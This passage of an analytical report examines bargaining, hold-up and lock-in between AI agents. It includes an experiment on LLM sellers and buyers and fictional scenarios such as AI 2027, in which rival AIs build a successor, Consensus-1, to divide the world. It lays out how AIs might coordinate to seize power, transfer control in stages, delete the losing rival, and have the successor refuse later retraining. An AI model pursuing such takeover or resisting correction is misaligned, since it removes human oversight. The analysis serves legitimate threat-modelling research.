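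### Why invest in terms that will change?

Even when renegotiation prevents conflict, it can discourage an agent from investing in a joint project, because the other agent can bargain for a share of the gains once the work is done. Economists call this hold-up. Suppose A could build a test system designed around B's features. Building it would lower A's payoff by 0.06 and add 0.10 to what the two produce together. If they will renegotiate afterwards and split the gain equally, A gets back only 0.05, which is less than it put in, so it doesn't build the system.

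Powell treats hold-up as closely related to the problem of shifting power. In his model, whoever holds power in the next period takes everything. Suppose the agent now in control can spend 0.2 to raise the next resource from 1 to 1.5. If it has a 50% chance of staying in control, investing raises its expected share by 0.25, which is more than it spends. If its chance is 30%, investing adds only 0.15, so it doesn't invest, and the two agents together miss a net gain of 0.3.

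An investment can also weaken the investor. If spending the 0.2 lowers the agent's chance of staying in control from 50% to 40%, its expected payoff next period rises only from 0.5 to 0.6, which again doesn't cover the cost. A would face this problem if its test system also taught B to manage without A.

### Two language models in a hold-up game

In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on a hold-up problem. One model played a seller who could adapt a product to a single buyer for $8,000. Adapting it raised its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, a net gain of $4,000. Nobody else would pay anything for it. The buyer could see whether the seller had adapted the product, but a court couldn't verify it, so a contract couldn't make the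 price depend on the adaptation.

The researchers told each model to maximise its own side's profit and compared five sets of rules. Four came from a laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, in which people played a game with the same structure. The table gives the share of pairs in which both sides took part and the seller adapted.

| Rules | What happens after the seller decides whether to adapt | People | AI agents |
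|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | The buyer names a price, and the seller accepts or refuses | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price | As with no contract, but the rules mention $15,000 as a common price | not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price | The sale goes ahead at $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option | The buyer may buy at $15,000, and otherwise there is no sale | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | The buyer may buy at $15,000 or offer a price of its own | 67.2% | 0% |

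The plain option works because the buyer will pay $15,000 only for the adapted product, so the seller spends $8,000 to adapt it and makes $7,000. If the buyer can let the option lapse and make a new offer, it will offer almost nothing, and the seller will accept because it has already spent the $8,000.

Three pairings of models each played 96 business scenarios under five sets of rules, for a total of 1,440 games. Sellers adapted in all 288 games with the option that ruled out renegotiation, and in none of the 864 games with no contract, a reference price or a renegotiable option. One Opus seller facing the renegotiable option wrote, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt." In the remaining 288 games, which had a fixed price, every buyer refused to sign.

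The buyers behaved as the sellers had expected. When Yao and colleagues told separate buyer agents that the seller had already adapted, none offered more than $1,000 for the product, even in versions that tripled all the other amounts.

The result also did not depend on the instruction to maximise profit. In 1,152 further games, half of them without that instruction, sellers again adapted every time under the plain option and never under the renegotiable option or with no contract.

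The models might have been repeating a textbook answer, since sellers in textbooks adapt when they have an option contract. To check this, the researchers lowered the option price in some games until the buyer would exercise the option even on an unadapted product, which made adapting a waste of money. None of the 48 sellers in these games adapted. In another test, the models played buyers who could invest, and a program played the seller. The models invested when they could name the price, but never when the program named it.

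People behaved differently under the renegotiable option. Hoppe and Schmitz argue that ordinary concern for the other side's payoff can't explain this, because the buyer is as free to set the price as with no contract. They think the contract gave people a benchmark for what each side deserved. The models seem to have treated the $15,000 as binding only when the rules enforced it. So experience with human partners may be a poor guide to how well a renegotiable compromise protects what AI agents put into it.

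Yao and colleagues recommend an option that rules out renegotiation, provided the parties can commit to this. When the agents' relative power is shifting, fixed terms let A invest safely but may give B less than it could get by leaving.

### What repeated dealings might change

Each game in the experiment was a single encounter with a small set of moves, and neither model had a reputation to protect. Yao and colleagues note that renegotiable contracts could become useful again in repeated relationships. GPT-6.1 Sol took part in every pairing, so the results don't show how two Opus agents would treat each other.

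Suppose the same buyer and seller expect to trade many times without a contract, and the buyer pays $10,000 for each adapted product. The seller makes $2,000 and the buyer $12,000 on each deal. The buyer could gain an extra $10,000 once by paying nothing for an adapted product. If the seller then stopped adapting, the buyer would get only unadapted products. Even if those were free, it would make $10,000 on each later deal, $2,000 less than before. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the buyer expects at least five more deals. At a price of $15,000, the arrangement would fail however often they traded, because the buyer would make more by getting unadapted products for almost nothing.

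Researchers have largely not tested whether current models would behave this way. Language models broke supply contracts less often when told they would deal with the same partner again, but Wyse and colleagues left repeated games and renegotiation to later work.

Even then, the buyer keeps paying only while it needs the seller. If an upgrade will let the buyer adapt the products itself after two more deals, it would lose less by cheating than the $10,000 it would gain. A seller that knows about the upgrade will stop adapting the products now.

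## The case that a compromise can be locked in

In the last example, the seller stops adapting its product because the buyer will still be free to cheat after its upgrade. Two AI agents might remove the freedom to cheat by replacing themselves with one successor built to pursue their compromise.

In the two-period example, A fought because it couldn't trust B, the rising agent, to keep to a division that would have left both better off. If a successor carries out that division instead, B's later strength doesn't matter, because B no longer exists to use it. The agents would then have the full commitment that the five-round example assumed.

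### From trading to merging

In 2008, Dai wrote that two AIs that want to cooperate can either trade or merge, as two companies can. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merged company avoids some of this, but it has to keep supervising managers and staff who have aims of their own. AIs could merge without this ongoing supervision. They would only have to check, while building the new AI, that it would pursue the agreed mix of goals. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, and concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only one remained.

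AIs that can't merge could instead rewrite themselves so that each pursues the joint goal. Someone has to verify and enforce these changes. A trusted third party could do it, but as Dai noticed, there is no third party once only two blocs are left.

By 2019, Dai expected AIs to coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can, by merging or otherwise. Designers will be able to choose from a much wider range of minds than evolution has produced. Some of those minds will be far better at coordinating, and designers will select for this ability because it is a competitive advantage. Dai also thought that human organisations struggle more with enforcing deals than with reaching them. For instance, everyone in a large company might gain if nobody shirked or built private empires, but the company cannot enforce such a deal.

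This argument makes it likely that some AIs will coordinate well, but it doesn't show that two particular AIs can enforce a particular deal. Competition may also produce skilled cheats, because an agent can gain by taking the benefits of cooperation without contributing its share. Dai pointed out that an AI that lets people shut it down or change how it works probably can't merge with one that doesn't, because the merged agent couldn't both allow this and refuse it. The two coding agents have a similar problem. Their developers upgrade them whenever they like, so neither agent can promise that its next version will keep the deal.

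### Moving power across in stages

To make the transfer, A and B would agree on a design for the successor, build it somewhere both can watch, gradually move their resources to it, and then shut themselves down. The last step looks the most dangerous, since an agent that kept running while its rival shut down would have no rival left. The successor needs to control most of the resources before either agent shuts down, so that one that refuses to shut down still faces a stronger opponent.

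*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast of the arrival of superhuman AI, describes how a compromise could be locked in. Rival AIs in the United States and China design a successor called Consensus-1, and each country gradually replaces its old AI with the new one. If one side defects when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight all of its adversary's infrastructure and the 30% of its own that now runs an AI loyal to the treaty.

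Suppose each side has 100 equally powerful data centres, and a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total force. Before the transfer, an attacker has a 50% chance. At 30% conversion, it has 70 data centres against 130, so its chance is 35%. At 50% conversion, its chance is 25%.

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the countries convert to the new AI at the same pace and aim to finish at about the same time. Otherwise, an agent that stalled would keep its full strength while its rival gave up the ability to fight for itself. The countries can also replace the most important chips first, so that even an early defector would lose a lot. They don't have to find every chip, because once a large majority runs the new AI, either country would have to win "a tough civil war" before it could attack the other. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect both sides to be able to hide some data centres,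 but the AI running on the converted infrastructure would be bound to hunt them down.

The reasoning is less secure if one agent grows stronger during the transfer. Suppose the agents convert a tenth of their original data centres each month, and B finds ways to get more out of the ones it hasn't converted. A's data centres and the converted ones don't improve. The table shows B's chance of winning if it attacks.

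| Months since the start | Share converted | B doesn't improve | B improves 20% a month | B improves 40% a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 49% | 57% |
| 4 | 40% | 30% | 47% | 62% |
| 6 | 60% | 20% | 43% | 65% |
| 8 | 80% | 10% | 32% | 62% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the treaty gives B half of the total and B would lose a tenth of the total by fighting, even if it won, B gains by attacking whenever its chance of winning is above 60%. B never gains by attacking if it improves by 20% a month, but at 40% a month it would gain by attacking at any point from the fourth month to the eighth. A can foresee this and would refuse to begin the transfer. The agents therefore have to finish the transfer before B can improve much, or stop B from improving until the transfer is over.

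### Three fictional treaties

Consensus-1 appears in both the "race" and "slowdown" endings of *AI 2027*. It also appears in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which changes some of the story's assumptions, including how many American companies are in the lead. These scenarios are fiction. They help show what such a deal would need, but they are not evidence that one would work.

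| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the story | 2029 | July 2028 | December 2027 |
| Parties | An American AI and a Chinese AI | An American AI and a Chinese AI | Agent-4, an AI hosted by over a dozen countries; Deep-2, a Chinese AI; Elara-3, an American AI |
| Terms | The successor takes on both AIs' values | The stronger American AI gets most of the resources in space, and the Chinese AI gets the rest | Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets 25% for the United States and its allies |
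| What Consensus-1 does | Pursues the combined values | Enforces the treaty | Enforces the treaty |
| Transition | The countries replace their chips under international monitoring | The countries replace their chips in step over several months | Nearly a year passes before enough suitable chips exist |

Only the race ending describes a merger in Dai's sense. In the other two stories, the AIs keep their own goals, and Consensus-1 enforces the boundary between their shares. This avoids the problem with weighting goals, where a small change in circumstances could direct every resource to one party's goal. But the original parties still exist, and one of them might eventually become too powerful for Consensus-1 to restrain. In the 2026 scenario, a ban on AI development prevents this at first, and a "speed limit" on AI progress later replaces the ban.

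Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of a more powerful government. Elara-3's share is harder to explain by relative power, since it would probably win an all-out conflict. Agent-4 and Deep-2 had put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. If Elara-3 would have won the other 90% of the time, the simple bargaining model implies that it should have accepted a quarter of the prize only if war would have done it harm worth at least 65% of the prize. AI Futures Project gives two reasons for the low share. Elara-3 cares about the people who would die in a war, and like the humans it represents, it prefers a small certain share to a gamble on getting everything. An agent with more to lose may therefore lock in poor terms even when it is stronger.

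The 2026 scenario also treats the transition as much harder. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and the new chips must be unable to run anything else. Until factories have made enough of them, the parties rely on measures that inspectors can check by eye. They shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a new AI. Intelligence agencies look for undeclared computers and hope to keep them below 5% of the total. In the table above, this corresponds to holding B's monthly improvement near zero. Once the parties have installed devices that show what each server is doing, they reconnect the cables. The first of the new chips arrive in the spring, and by the end of the year Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips.

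Kokotajlo and colleagues call much of their forecast guesswork. They expect that building an AI to obey a treaty will be easy once people know how to give a superintelligence the goals they intend, which nobody can do today. But they expect that the replacement itself "will still be tricky". In the 2026 scenario, the treaty could fail at any time during the first months. The story follows the branch in which it holds, largely because that branch was easier to model. Even at the end, the three AIs are only fairly certain that Consensus-1 will honour their shares.

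The agreement between the two scenarios is also weak evidence, because the later one borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. Its main author tried two other endings, one of them without Consensus-1, and both ran into problems. He isn't sure whether he came back to the idea because it is the natural solution or because he couldn't think of another.

### Why a rising agent would sign

Locking in the terms protects the declining agent, so the rising agent needs a reason to agree. In the two-period example, B agrees because A can attack today, and B expects 0.3 from that fight but 0.4 from the locked deal. If A couldn't attack until the second period, B could refuse to sign, keep the whole of the first resource, and later offer A the 0.2 that it could get by fighting. B would do better to wait, because it would end up with 1.8, more than A could offer in any treaty.

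The 2026 scenario follows this logic. At first Agent-4 and Deep-2 need no successor to keep them cooperating. Each would like to seize power alone once cooperation stops being useful, but neither is strong enough to do without the other. This balance doesn't protect them from Elara-3, which has far more computing power and will soon surpass them both, so they press for a settlement while they can still do great damage. Elara-3 advises the American government to take the threat seriously, partly because the two AIs don't fear retaliation as human leaders do.

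In comments that AI Futures Project published with the story, Kokotajlo says these events are a bit too fast and too optimistic. He suggests that the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or that there might have been a world war. If the rising side didn't believe the threat, it would keep racing and win, unless the threat was real, in which case there would be war.

The declining agent's threat also has to last. If the transfer takes a year and A will be harmless in six months, B can sign, find reasons for delay, and walk away once A can no longer punish it. Long negotiations help B in the same way. A's best protection is to insist that B convert its most important systems early, while A can still fight. B may see this as risky, since it would be disarming while A is still at its strongest.

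### How long a goal could last

Once a successor is in charge, it might keep to its goal for a very long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would make this technically feasible. AGI could preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values without error, and institutions built from it could competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

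The argument relies on computers' ability to copy information exactly and repair damaged copies. Suppose a successor keeps three copies of its goal and regularly compares them, correcting any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong about a given digit at each check, the chance that at least two are wrong at once is about three in a million. With five copies, the chance that a majority is wrong is about one in a hundred million. These figures hold only if errors strike each copy independently. Keeping the copies far apart makes it unlikely that one fire or war will destroy them all. A flaw in the original text would be in every copy, so the checks would preserve it.

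Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, accepts the argument and contrasts digital rulers with human ones. North Korea's government has tried to keep its ideology intact, but each new leader has differed in personality, health and competence. An AI ruler would not need a successor. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists AGI-enforced institutions among the events that are fairly likely to occur within our lifetimes and could have extremely persistent effects.

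Finnveden and colleagues hold that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could disrupt such an institution, and a rising agent that wants better terms is a source of intelligent action. Error correction protects a goal from accidents, but it can't stop a party that has the power and the motive to rewrite it. The goal will last only if the transfer has already left both original agents unable to rewrite it, or if neither of them still exists after the merger. Exact copying also helps only if an AI has a goal that someone can identify and copy, which may not be true of neural networks.

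A merged agent may also meet rivals that took no part in the merger. The economist Robin Hanson points out in his Overcoming Bias blog post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Another company's AI could pose the same problem much sooner, and the merged agent would then have to fight or bargain again.

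### What a weaker agent can check

In *AI-2027 Response*, Gatlen Culp doubts that the AIs in the race ending could merge, even if both wanted to. If one AI is much more capable, the weaker one can't tell whether the successor they are building together is honest or secretly serves the stronger one. Culp compares this to the market for used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only a price that allows for the risk, and owners of good cars may then refuse to sell.

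Suspicion could prevent an honest deal. In this report's first example, B expected 0.3 from fighting, and A would give up at most 0.5. If B thinks there is a 25% chance that the successor will give it nothing, it needs a promised share of at least 0.4 to expect 0.3. If it thinks the chance is above 40%, it needs more than 0.5, which A won't give. The deal then fails even if A has done nothing wrong, unless A can prove it.

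If the successor is dishonest, staged replacement makes B's position worse, because the data centres that B has converted will fight for A. If B discovers the fraud at 30% conversion, it has 70 data centres against 130. Staged replacement protects against a defector only if both sides have good reason to trust the new AI from the start.

Dai hoped that checking a new AI during its construction would be easier than checking an existing one. That seems plausible when the two designers are equally skilled, since each can refuse any part it doesn't understand. When one designer is far ahead, the other may have to choose between a successor too simple to do the job and one too complicated to check. Whether agents can inspect each other's code well enough is a separate question, but a growing gap in ability makes inspection harder. That gap is also the reason for wanting a locked deal.

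The other difficulty is that designing, checking and agreeing on a successor could take so long that human overseers become suspicious or someone else builds a more capable AI. For a true merger, Culp guesses from intuition that there is a 90.1% chance the American AI would need more than a year to extract its own values and transplant them with over 99% accuracy. An AI that only enforces a division of resources wouldn't need to contain either party's values, so the designers might finish it sooner.

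The longer a declining agent spends checking the successor's design, the less likely it is to be cheated, but the weaker its threat to attack becomes. If it needs a year to check the design and will lose its ability to fight within six months, it has to either attack or sign something it doesn't fully understand.

### A lottery over which agent survives

Because combining two sets of values looks hard, Culp considers a cruder deal, which he credits to Alek Westover. Suppose a fight between the two AIs has a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance of the stronger one winning, and a 10% chance of the weaker one winning. Instead of fighting, they could draw lots and delete the loser.

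| Outcome | Fight | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger AI survives alone | 40% | 80% |
| Weaker AI survives alone | 10% | 20% |
| Neither survives | 50% | 0% |

The lottery keeps the four-to-one ratio between the AIs' chances and removes the outcome that both want to avoid, so each is twice as likely to survive. Other odds would also work, because the stronger AI gains from any lottery that gives it more than a 40% chance, and the weaker one from any that gives it more than 10%. If each took half of the 50 percentage points that a fight would waste, the odds would be 65 to 35.

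Neither AI has to understand the other's values or divide anything. But somebody has to delete the loser, and as Culp acknowledges, no stronger third party exists to do it. If each AI could delete the other, either could do so before the draw.

Dai gave an example of what happens without enforcement. Country A would conquer country B in a war with probability 0.9, and each would lose a trillion dollars. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead, with A winning on nine of the ten sides. But if A loses the roll, it can go to war anyway and win with probability 0.9. B's chance of being conquered is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so B is better off refusing to roll. Paying B to surrender wouldn't work either, because A could take the payment back after taking over.

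The same thing happens with the two AIs. Suppose the weaker one would accept deletion if it lost the draw, but the stronger one would fight. The stronger AI then survives with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. The weaker one survives only if it wins both the draw and the fight that follows, with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, compared with 0.1 if it had fought at the start.

The AIs could solve this by first handing their power to a successor that draws the lots and deletes the loser. This successor would be much simpler to design than one that has to pursue a mixture of values forever, so a weaker AI might find it easier to check. The AIs would still need a safe way to transfer power to it.

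### Circumstances the designers did not foresee

Even if the successor is honest and the transfer succeeds, the agents chose the terms based on their understanding of the world at the time, which may turn out to be wrong. For example, the agent that combined the paperclip and thumbtack goals switched entirely from one to the other after a single discovery, without breaking its instructions.

Fixed shares prevent that reversal, but someone still has to decide what they are shares of. In the online discussion of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, one reader doubted that ownership would mean much on such a scale. Another replied that Consensus-1's robotic police would make it meaningful by stopping Agent-4 from using more than 25% of the resources in space. But suppose the treaty divides space by volume, and the AIs later learn that nearly all the usable energy is in Deep-2's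 half. Agent-4 would argue that it was promised a quarter of what is useful, while Deep-2 would insist on the division by volume. Consensus-1 would have to choose between these interpretations, and its choice could be worth more than anything the parties won in the negotiations.

The designers could limit this discretion by writing detailed rules, but then the successor may enforce a rule that no longer suits anyone. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 puts the treaty above any later order and any attempt to retrain it. This stops an agent that gains power from rewriting the terms in its favour, but it would also stop the parties from jointly correcting a mistake, such as a permanent limit on a technology that later proves harmless.

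The parties could instead allow changes that all of them accept. The successor would then have to tell willing consent from consent under pressure, since a party that had grown stronger might threaten the others without breaking the treaty's wording. After a full merger there would be no parties left to ask, so the successor would have to work out what A and B would have agreed to if they had known what would happen later. The answer depends on whether it imagines them bargaining with the strength they had when they signed or the strength they would have had by now.

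## The case that a shared goal drifts through repeated mergers

A merged agent that follows its terms exactly can still merge with other agents. Each time, the agents involved may see merging as better than refusing. After several mergers, though, the shared goal may have little to do with what the first founders wanted, even if no agent broke a promise. The arithmetic is simplest if a goal's weight in the merged agent equals its share of the resources, although in practice the two often differ.

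### How shares depend on partners, order and timing

Suppose A merges with B on equal terms, the result merges with C on equal terms, and so on. A's goal makes up half of the shared goal after the first merger, a quarter after the second, and 1/32, or about 3%, after the fifth.

Whether 3% is a bad deal for A depends on how powerful the newcomers are. If each one is as powerful as the merged agent it joins, total power doubles with each merger, so A contributed one unit out of 32 and its share matches its contribution. If each newcomer is only as powerful as A was at the start, A contributed one unit out of six, or 17%, but still ends up with 3%.

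Merging on equal terms also makes the order matter. The table shows what happens to three agents of equal power.

| Order | Equal terms at each merger (A, B, C) | Terms in proportion to power (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, then C | 25%, 25%, 50% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| A with C, then B | 25%, 50%, 25% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| B with C, then A | 50%, 25%, 25% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

If each merger is on equal terms, the last agent to join gets half, so every agent would like the others to merge first. But A and B would often refuse to give C that much. If their chance of beating C is two thirds, in line with their share of the total power, they will accept half only if a fight would do them damage worth at least a sixth of the resource.

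A smaller effect remains even when the agents bargain from their outside options. Say each could get 0.3 by fighting, and a three-way deal splits the remaining 0.1 equally, so each gets a third. If A and B merge first, they face C as one party with an outside option of 0.6. Together they get half of the remaining 0.1, which leaves A and B with 0.325 each and C with 0.35.

The timing of mergers can matter much more than their order. Suppose A, B and C start with one unit of power each, and B then grows to four. Agents that merge before B grows do so on equal terms, and those that merge afterwards do so in proportion to their power.

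| When they merge | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three before B grows | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A and B before, C after | 42% | 42% | 17% |
| All three after | 17% | 67% | 17% |

In the middle row, the merged agent has A's one unit and B's four by the time it meets C. It brings five of the six units and gets five sixths, which it still divides equally between A's and B's goals. The early merger shifts 25 percentage points from B's goal to A's.

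B wouldn't accept those terms if it knew that it was about to grow and A couldn't threaten it, but it might if it didn't know which of the two would grow. If A and B are equally likely to be the one that reaches four units, waiting gives each an equal chance of a 67% or 17% share, an average of 42%. The early merger works as insurance because it gives each of them that 42% for certain. The shares of the final goal then depend on which agents happened to insure each other before the growth came.

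### The successor makes the next decision

A no longer exists by the time of the second merger. The merged agent judges C's offer by the compromise goal, so it may accept terms that A would have refused.

In the earlier example of two coding agents, A wants reliable software and B wants new features. A third agent, C, wants frequent releases, which help features and hurt reliability. The table gives made-up scores for how well each goal is met.

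| | Reliability | Features | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B stay separate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A and B merge | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The merged agent merges with C | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.425 |

The merged agent gives both goals equal weight, so it prefers 0.425 to 0.40 and merges with C. It works as A and B built it to, but reliability ends up worse off than if A had never merged with anyone.

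Human organisations can change direction in a similar way. *Policy Persistence and Drift in Organizations* (Gieczewski, 2020) cites a model of trade unions by the economist Gene Grossman. When foreign competition forces a firm to lay off workers, the junior ones go first. The typical remaining member is more senior and more secure, so the union may press for higher wages just when its industry is struggling, even if no member has changed their mind.

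Reliability did badly in the coding example because C's goal fitted B's better than A's. If C had cared about security, the second merger might have helped A's goal more than B's. Over many mergers these effects could partly cancel out, but a founder has more reason to worry if few other agents have goals that fit well with its own.

### When a smaller share is worth more

Dilution need not leave a founder's goal with fewer resources, because the total can grow faster than the goal's share shrinks. Suppose A starts with one unit of resources, and A or its successor merges five times, each time with a partner of equal size. Each merger also raises the combined resources by 20%, since the agents stop guarding against each other and duplicating work. After five mergers the total is about 80 units, and A's 1/32 share is about 2.5 units, up from one.

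The result is worse if a small partner gets equal terms. Suppose A and B hold two units between them, one each, and C brings one. If C's goal gets half of the three units, A's goal gets a quarter, or 0.75, which is less than the one unit it started with. For A's goal to keep its one unit, the merger would have to raise the total to four. Even 0.75 could be a good result if the alternative was a war with C, so the merger should be compared with what would have happened without it rather than with what A had before.

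For some goals, no increase in the total makes up for a smaller share. The staple-making AI in Dai's example gains nothing from a share below 60%. An agent that mainly wants its rivals' goals to fail would also lose from a merger that makes everyone richer. At the other extreme, an agent that wants a single well-run factory may be happy with a 3% share.

Resources also can't grow forever. Once a merged agent controls everything within reach, one goal can gain resources only if another loses them. The agent's priorities can still change, even if no other agents are left to merge with.

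### A fixed rule with moving priorities

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties that build a machine to act for both of them. They have different goals and different beliefs about how the world works. A policy for the machine is Pareto optimal if and only if there are two starting weights, w_A and w_B, such that at every step the machine chooses the action that maximises

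w_A × P_A × E_A + w_B × P_B × E_B.

The weights w_A and w_B describe how much the machine favours each party at the start, and they never change. P_A is the probability that A's original beliefs assigned to everything the machine has observed so far. It takes the machine's past actions as given, so A can't raise P_A by predicting those actions correctly. E_A is how well A expects its own goal to be served if the machine takes the action being considered, given what the machine has observed. P_B and E_B are the same quantities for B.

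The rule is recursive because E_A and E_B depend on the machine's later actions. One solves it by finding the best action at the final step and working backwards. At any moment, the machine's priority on A's goal is w_A × P_A, which rises relative to B's whenever A's beliefs predicted the latest observation better than B's did.

In the cake example from the first section, Alice was 90% sure of a red cake and Bob was equally sure of a green one, and each valued a whole cake at 30 and half at 20. If they start with weights of 0.5 and the cake turns out to be red, Alice's priority is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The machine has three options:

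- Give Alice the whole cake: 0.45 × 30 = 13.5
- Split it: 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10
- Give Bob the whole cake: 0.05 × 30 = 1.5

Alice gets the cake. If it is green, the same calculation gives it to Bob. The machine therefore carries out the bet, from which Alice and Bob each expected 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

If Alice and Bob had disagreed less, they would have split the cake evenly. If each were only 60% sure, giving Alice the whole red cake would score 0.5 × 0.6 × 30 = 9, less than the 10 from splitting it. With these utilities, they bet only if each is more than two thirds sure.

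Over many observations, however, even mild disagreements compound. Suppose the machine sees 100 cakes before it has to divide anything. Alice thinks each has a 60% chance of being red, Bob thinks 40%, and 60 turn out to be red. Each red cake multiplies Alice's priority relative to Bob's by 1.5, and each green one divides it by 1.5. The net effect is to multiply it by 1.5 to the power of 20, so the machine now gives Alice's goal roughly 3,300 times as much priority as Bob's.

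Bob's goal has lost almost all its influence, although nobody has renegotiated the compromise and Alice hasn't become more powerful. A compromise can therefore change what it favours even when it is locked in. Bob can't complain that the machine broke the deal, because he agreed to the rule, expecting to win.

Critch points out that the formula looks like ordinary learning, as if the machine were unsure whether A's beliefs and goal or B's beliefs and goal were correct, and updated on the evidence. He suggests that if people's minds worked similarly, such a shift might feel like finding the answer to a moral question. An observer who doesn't know the original terms could think that a merged agent following this rule is changing its values.

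### What happens to the losing party

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent that follows the rule as it moves around a grid representing a frozen lake. One party wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice makes one move in five go wrong.

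In the first test, every move succeeded. The agent set off towards goal 2, but each successful move multiplied the second party's relative priority by 0.8. After eight moves, that priority had fallen to 17% of its starting level, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In the second test, the ice was slippery and the first move went wrong. Because the first party had considered this impossible, its priority fell to zero and would have stayed there whatever happened next.

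Desai and colleagues then ran 100 simulations from every point on the agent's path to estimate how each loser would have seen its prospects. The party that expected slippery ice kept expecting a good result until the agent turned. Its expected reward then fell sharply. The researchers note that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

The theorem doesn't cover that temptation. Critch and Russell say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties remain willing to uphold them once the bets are settled. They leave the case where parties keep some control over the machine to future work. Critch also notes that the rule ignores outside options. Giving A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0 satisfies the rule, although B would never sign.

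In the cake example, suppose Bob could still get 5 by seizing part of a red cake. The machine offers him nothing, so he seizes that part. If Alice expects this and knows she would do the same with a green cake, the bet is worth less to both of them, and they may settle for an even split. The rule therefore suits parties that have given up their power to a successor better than parties that have kept it. In a full merger, the losing founder no longer exists and can't leave, so the weight given to its goal can shrink without any risk of breakdown.

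### Adding more parties

Critch remarks in a footnote that his results extend to any number of players "combined successively in any order". Suppose A and B merge with equal weights, and the merged agent then merges with C, with weights of two thirds for the merged agent and one third for C. A, B and C each end up with a weight of one third. They could have reached the same weights if B and C had merged first.

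The theorem is consistent with the earlier table, in which the order mattered, because it doesn't determine which weights the parties will choose. Weights of 25, 25 and 50 also give a Pareto-optimal policy. The order of mergers doesn't rule out any set of weights, but it can change which one the parties negotiate.

The theorem also assumes that the parties all know the policy, know one another's beliefs, and still disagree after taking one another's views into account. They must agree on the machine's possible observations and actions and on its number of steps. The machine must be able to choose between whole policies by lottery at the start.

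The last requirement is that the parties settle the policy before the machine observes anything, which real mergers spread over years would not satisfy. Suppose A, B and C start with equal weights, and A and C each gave the first observation a probability of 90%, while B gave it 10%. If all three merged before the observation, their weights afterwards are 47%, 5% and 47%. If only A and B merged before it, their weights afterwards are 90% and 10%. When C then joins with a weight of one third, the result is 60%, 7% and 33%. C gets no credit for a prediction it made before joining, unless it can prove that it made the prediction and bargain for a higher weight.

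The merged agent also has to keep its founders' beliefs separate. If A and B had averaged their forecasts to 50%, nobody could later tell which of them had been right or settle the bet.

### Procedures that survive a merger

When a commenter raised Critch's result in an online discussion of AI coordination, Dai replied that AIs able to merge would use decision procedures that are "closed under" merging. This means that two agents using such a procedure can always combine into one that also uses it, just as adding two whole numbers always gives another whole number. Dai compared this with the attention researchers already give to procedures that an agent would keep if it could rewrite itself.

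The simplest kind of agent, with one set of beliefs and one fixed utility function, doesn't meet this condition. According to Critch's theorem, when two such agents disagree about the facts, their best successor has priorities that change with the evidence, so it is a different kind of agent from either of them. Its partners in the next merger would have to negotiate with a more complicated agent.

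Dai thought that updateless decision theory might already be closed under merging. An agent that follows it uses its original beliefs to choose what to do after every possible observation, and doesn't reconsider that policy later. Two such agents could put all their bets into a joint policy at the start, and the merged agent would also carry out a policy chosen in advance. Dai had not spent much time on the idea, and set aside agents' uncertainty about mathematical and logical facts they haven't worked out.

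If Dai is right, an agent could merge many times without changing how it makes decisions. That would remove one source of confusion, since each new partner would know what kind of agent it was joining, but it wouldn't preserve the founders' goals. After five mergers on equal terms, a founder would still be left with about a 3% share of the merged goal, and it would still lose its bets if it predicted badly.

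### Why farsighted agents may refuse the first merger

An agent that foresees drift can avoid it by never merging. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analyse this choice in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). In one of their examples, an elite rules an absolute monarchy but would prefer a constitutional monarchy, in which the middle class has more power. The middle class would then use that power to bring in full democracy, which the elite likes least. A shortsighted elite adopts the constitutional monarchy and ends up with democracy, while a farsighted elite keeps the absolute monarchy, even though both groups prefer a constitutional monarchy to an absolute one.

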